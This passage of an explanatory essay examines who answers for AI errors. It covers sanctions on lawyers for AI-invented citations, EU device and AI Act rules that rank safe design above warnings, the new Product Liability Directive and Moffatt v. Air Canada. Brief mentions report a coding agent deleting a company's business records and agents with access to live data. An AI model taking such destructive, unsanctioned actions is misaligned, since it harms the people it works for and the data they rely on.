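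Courts and regulators have mostly written more rules instead. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires people to verify that the authorities in their filings exist and are accurately cited. California's State Bar has proposed a similar change to its rules for lawyers. These rules make the duty clear, but Rollo's firm already had a clear policy.

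### Who answers for the error

The person who signs a filing usually pays the penalty for invented citations. In *Leiske*, Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. Brinsa reports that she later ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalise his firm, because it had a policy and training. This gives firms a good reason to have a policy but less reason to check whether anyone follows it.

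Penalties vary widely. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in Canada. The largest American figure in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The judge found that deleting the fake cases but keeping their statements of law was a cover-up.

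Once invented citations are discovered, a lawyer's honesty about them often matters as much as the error. The US District Court for the District of Delaware declined to punish a lawyer who disclosed his mistakes quickly and took full responsibility. By contrast, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500. The court said, as quoted by Vaquill, that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

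The other side also has to spend time finding the errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that made lawyers and their firms repay the cost of that work. But opponents who miss the errors may get nothing. The ABA Journal reports that the court in a California appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, which had not noticed them. In practice, each side now has some duty to check the other's AI output.

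No court appears to have held an AI vendor liable for an invented citation in a filing. Courts often do not establish which product was involved. Vaquill found that the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Without that information, a lawyer would struggle to show that a particular product was at fault, and the vendor may never learn of the error it needs to fix.

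## Laws and standards that rank design above instructions

Courts have mostly held the lawyers who sign filings responsible for checking AI-written citations, but product safety rules usually start with the manufacturer. Several require the manufacturer to make the product itself as safe as it can, then add protection against the remaining dangers, and rely on warnings and training last. A company that sells medical AI in Europe therefore may not leave a fault in place just because it has told doctors how to avoid it.

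### Three versions of the same order

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software, ranks design above instructions. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), has almost the same order. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act has a similar one for "high-risk" systems.

| Rank | ISO 14971 | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Article 9 |
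|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inherently safe design and manufacture | "Safe design and manufacture" | "Adequate design and development" |
| 2 | Protective measures in the device or in its manufacture | "Adequate protection measures, including alarms if necessary" | "Adequate mitigation and control measures" |
| 3 | Safety information and, where appropriate, training | Warnings and, where appropriate, training | Information and, where appropriate, training for deployers |

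ISO 14971 and the Medical Device Regulation both state that this is an order of priority. Article 9 only implies a ranking, by limiting its second step to "risks that cannot be eliminated". Under all three, a manufacturer that has improved the design must still tell users about the risks that remain.

Under an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers could not count warnings and other information for users as reducing a risk. The current European regulation lists such information as one way to control risk, but puts it last.

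### Why design comes first

A warning works only if each user reads it, remembers it and follows it every time. A safer design also protects people who are new, tired or in a hurry. It may also be cheaper overall, because the maker changes the design once, while a thousand clinics would each have to train their staff to follow the warning and check that they do. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a product with many users, that is often the maker.

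American product liability law has a similar principle. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, generally calls a design defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Its commentary adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", because users may not receive them, may be inattentive, or may have little motivation to follow them.

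The previous edition, from 1965, allowed a seller to assume that users would read and obey a warning. The Texas Supreme Court had to choose between the two views in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A 16-inch tyre had exploded and injured a mechanic who was fitting it to a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tyre warned against this. The court followed the newer view and upheld the finding that the tyre was defective. Competitors already used a stronger inner edge that made such explosions less likely.

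The American principle has limits. The injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The *Restatement* also sets a much more lenient standard for prescription medical devices, although many courts have not adopted that part. Whether software counts as a product is less settled in the United States than in Europe.

### A skin-image reader and a line in the manual

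Suppose that a European company sells a program that reads photographs of moles, and learns that surgical ink causes many more false alarms, as the Heidelberg researchers found with a network already on the market. It responds by adding one line to the manual, telling doctors not to photograph marked skin. Under the Medical Device Regulation, it would first have to consider the two higher steps:

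1. Safe design: the company could retrain the network to ignore ink.
2. Protective measures: the software could search each photograph for the colour of the ink and ask the doctor for a clean picture.
3. Information: only after these steps could the company rely on the manual for any risk that remained.

The company might have a good reason not to retrain. The regulation requires it to reduce risks as far as possible, but "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". In a made-up example, clinics submit 10,000 photographs a year, and 500 of them contain ink. Retraining would prevent 150 false alarms on the inked photographs, but the network would miss two more melanomas on the clean ones. The company could reasonably argue that the two missed cancers outweigh the 150 avoided false alarms.

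That argument would not excuse leaving out the colour check, which does not alter the network's scores on clean photographs. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used a colour search to find inked photographs, although they had to correct the results by hand. To justify leaving the check out, the company would need evidence, for example that it would miss most of the ink or reject so many clean photographs that doctors would stop using the product.

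If the manual tells doctors not to mark a mole before photographing it, the manufacturer would also have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers have to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it is easy to foresee that some doctors will mark the mole anyway. A test of how often doctors follow the instruction would help. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess most medical AI before it goes on sale, and it could ask for this evidence.

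### What "technically feasible" leaves open

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The wording in the original proposal was "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticises that wording for leaving no room to consider cost, and argues for a standard based on reasonableness.

The final wording does not mention cost either. Retraining might cost one company $50,000 and another $5 million because the second has to collect new photographs, but it would be technically feasible for both. The second company could point to another part of Article 9, which limits the article to risks that design or technical information can "reasonably" reduce. It is unclear how high the cost would have to be for retraining to count as unreasonable.

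It is also unclear how much evidence is needed to show that a fix is feasible. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's results on a substitute network give a manufacturer good reason to try their method, but don't prove it would work on the commercial product.

Providers must test their systems against measures and thresholds that they define in advance. A provider that tests only on clean photographs could meet its own accuracy target without finding the problem with ink. A regulator enforcing the ranking would therefore have to examine what the provider chose to test as well as the results.

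### Where software guards fit

The legal ranking does not match the division between model fixes and practice fixes. The table shows where five fixes would probably rank if device rules applied to all of them.

| Fix | Type | Likely legal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a network to ignore ink | Model fix | Safe design |
| Remove a coding agent's access to live data | Practice fix | Safe design |
| Check each photograph for ink | Practice fix | Protective measure |
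| Show a warning that a clinician must acknowledge | Practice fix | Protective measure |
| Tell doctors to keep ink out of photographs | Practice fix | Information |

Limiting an agent's access leaves the trained model unchanged, but it removes the danger without anyone having to remember a rule. It therefore belongs near the top of the law's ranking of safety measures, alongside retraining.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Its examples of safeguards include both changes to the model, such as training it to refuse, and measures around it, such as checking prompts and filtering output. The regulation does not rank them.

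It also matters who builds a guard. An ink check is part of the design if the manufacturer includes it in the product. If a clinic writes its own check, patients may be just as safe, but the manufacturer can't count that check when it has to show that it followed the order.

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a provider's instructions to describe known circumstances that can affect accuracy and, when appropriate, what the input data should be like. The warning about ink therefore belongs in the manual even if the provider also retrains the network.

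*Article 26* then requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, so a line in the manual creates a legal duty for the clinic. Deployers have several other duties:

- They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- They must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
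- They must monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when people follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them.

Providers and deployers share responsibility for human oversight. *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, "when technically feasible", or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to ignore its output or stop it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

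Awareness of a risk may not help much. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem were no more careful with coding agents than those who didn't. A provider whose only oversight measure is a warning about automation bias would be relying on human attention, which the ranking puts last.

A deployer that changes the model can take on some of the maker's responsibilities. Under the *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a diagnostic model on its own might fall under this rule, but one that only changed how its staff worked would not. This gives hospitals a legal reason to prefer practice fixes even where retraining would work better.

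### When the rules apply

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, so its ranking already binds companies that sell medical AI in the EU. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

| Rules | Start date |
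|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the vast majority of medical AI will have to meet both the device rules and the AI Act. That may change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 that the AI Act apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

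Coding agents, office assistants and lawyers' research tools are generally not high-risk under the Act, so Article 9 doesn't require their makers to put design first. The July amendments also narrowed one of the criteria for classing AI as high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AI that a product uses only for things like convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

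The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply to those already on the market when the duties begin unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This could discourage some improvements. For example, redesigning an old network in 2029 to ignore ink might bring the product under the Act, while adding a line to the manual would not. Medical device makers would have less to gain from avoiding a redesign, because the device rules already require them to put design first.

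### A patient's claim under the new liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive covers software and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that, after a correction to the text, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. Each member state also has to put the directive into national law. By August 2026, only three of the 27 had done so, and another 12 had drafted legislation.

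Suppose that ink causes a false alarm and a surgeon removes a harmless mole. The patient would have to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but several rules would help:

- A warning "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe".
- If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume that it is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A company that ignored the order in the Medical Device Regulation could therefore weaken its own defence.
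- The doctor's failure to follow the manual does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.
- The manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to the patient.

In many countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A manufacturer would have difficulty proving this about a defect involving ink, because the Heidelberg study appeared in 2019. The directive does protect manufacturers that improve their products, since releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

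The directive compensates people rather than companies, and only for some kinds of loss. Lost data counts only if nobody used it for professional purposes, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A company like PocketOS, whose business records a coding agent deleted, would have to rely on its contracts or other national law. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as overpaying for a plane ticket because of a chatbot's mistake.

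### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal decided a case about that kind of loss in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied later, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

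Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

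The Air Canada decision rests on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information, and not on a ranking of fixes. But the tribunal treated the link much as product law treats a warning, because correct information elsewhere on the site did not excuse the chatbot's wrong answer. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case offers little guidance on how a company and its AI supplier should divide the cost of an error.

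### Blame and control

Moffatt won against a company, but in many accidents the blame falls on an individual worker. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person in an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misjudged the situation partly because a control room light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

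The manual's line about ink could have the same effect. The doctor would have broken the instructions, the clinic would have failed in its duty to follow them, and the manufacturer could point to its warning. Amazon also blamed the person nearest the machine when it said "user error" caused its Kiro outage, and courts do the same when they fine lawyers for citations an AI system invented.

However, deployers control many things that a maker cannot see. The maker of a coding agent doesn't know which files on a customer's computer contain a key to the live database, and the maker of a skin-image reader doesn't know whether a clinic marks moles before or after photographing them. If the maker had to answer for every consequence of such choices, deployers would have less reason to take care. Article 26 reflects this by making deployers responsible for input data only "to the extent" that they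 control it.

However, control over a fact is not enough to put most of the blame on someone who can't tell that it matters. A dermatologist controls the pen, but gets no sign that ink has raised the score. Until the manufacturer adds a warning, it is unfair to mostly blame a dermatologist who forgot one line in a manual. One who saw a clear warning and dismissed it would deserve a larger share.
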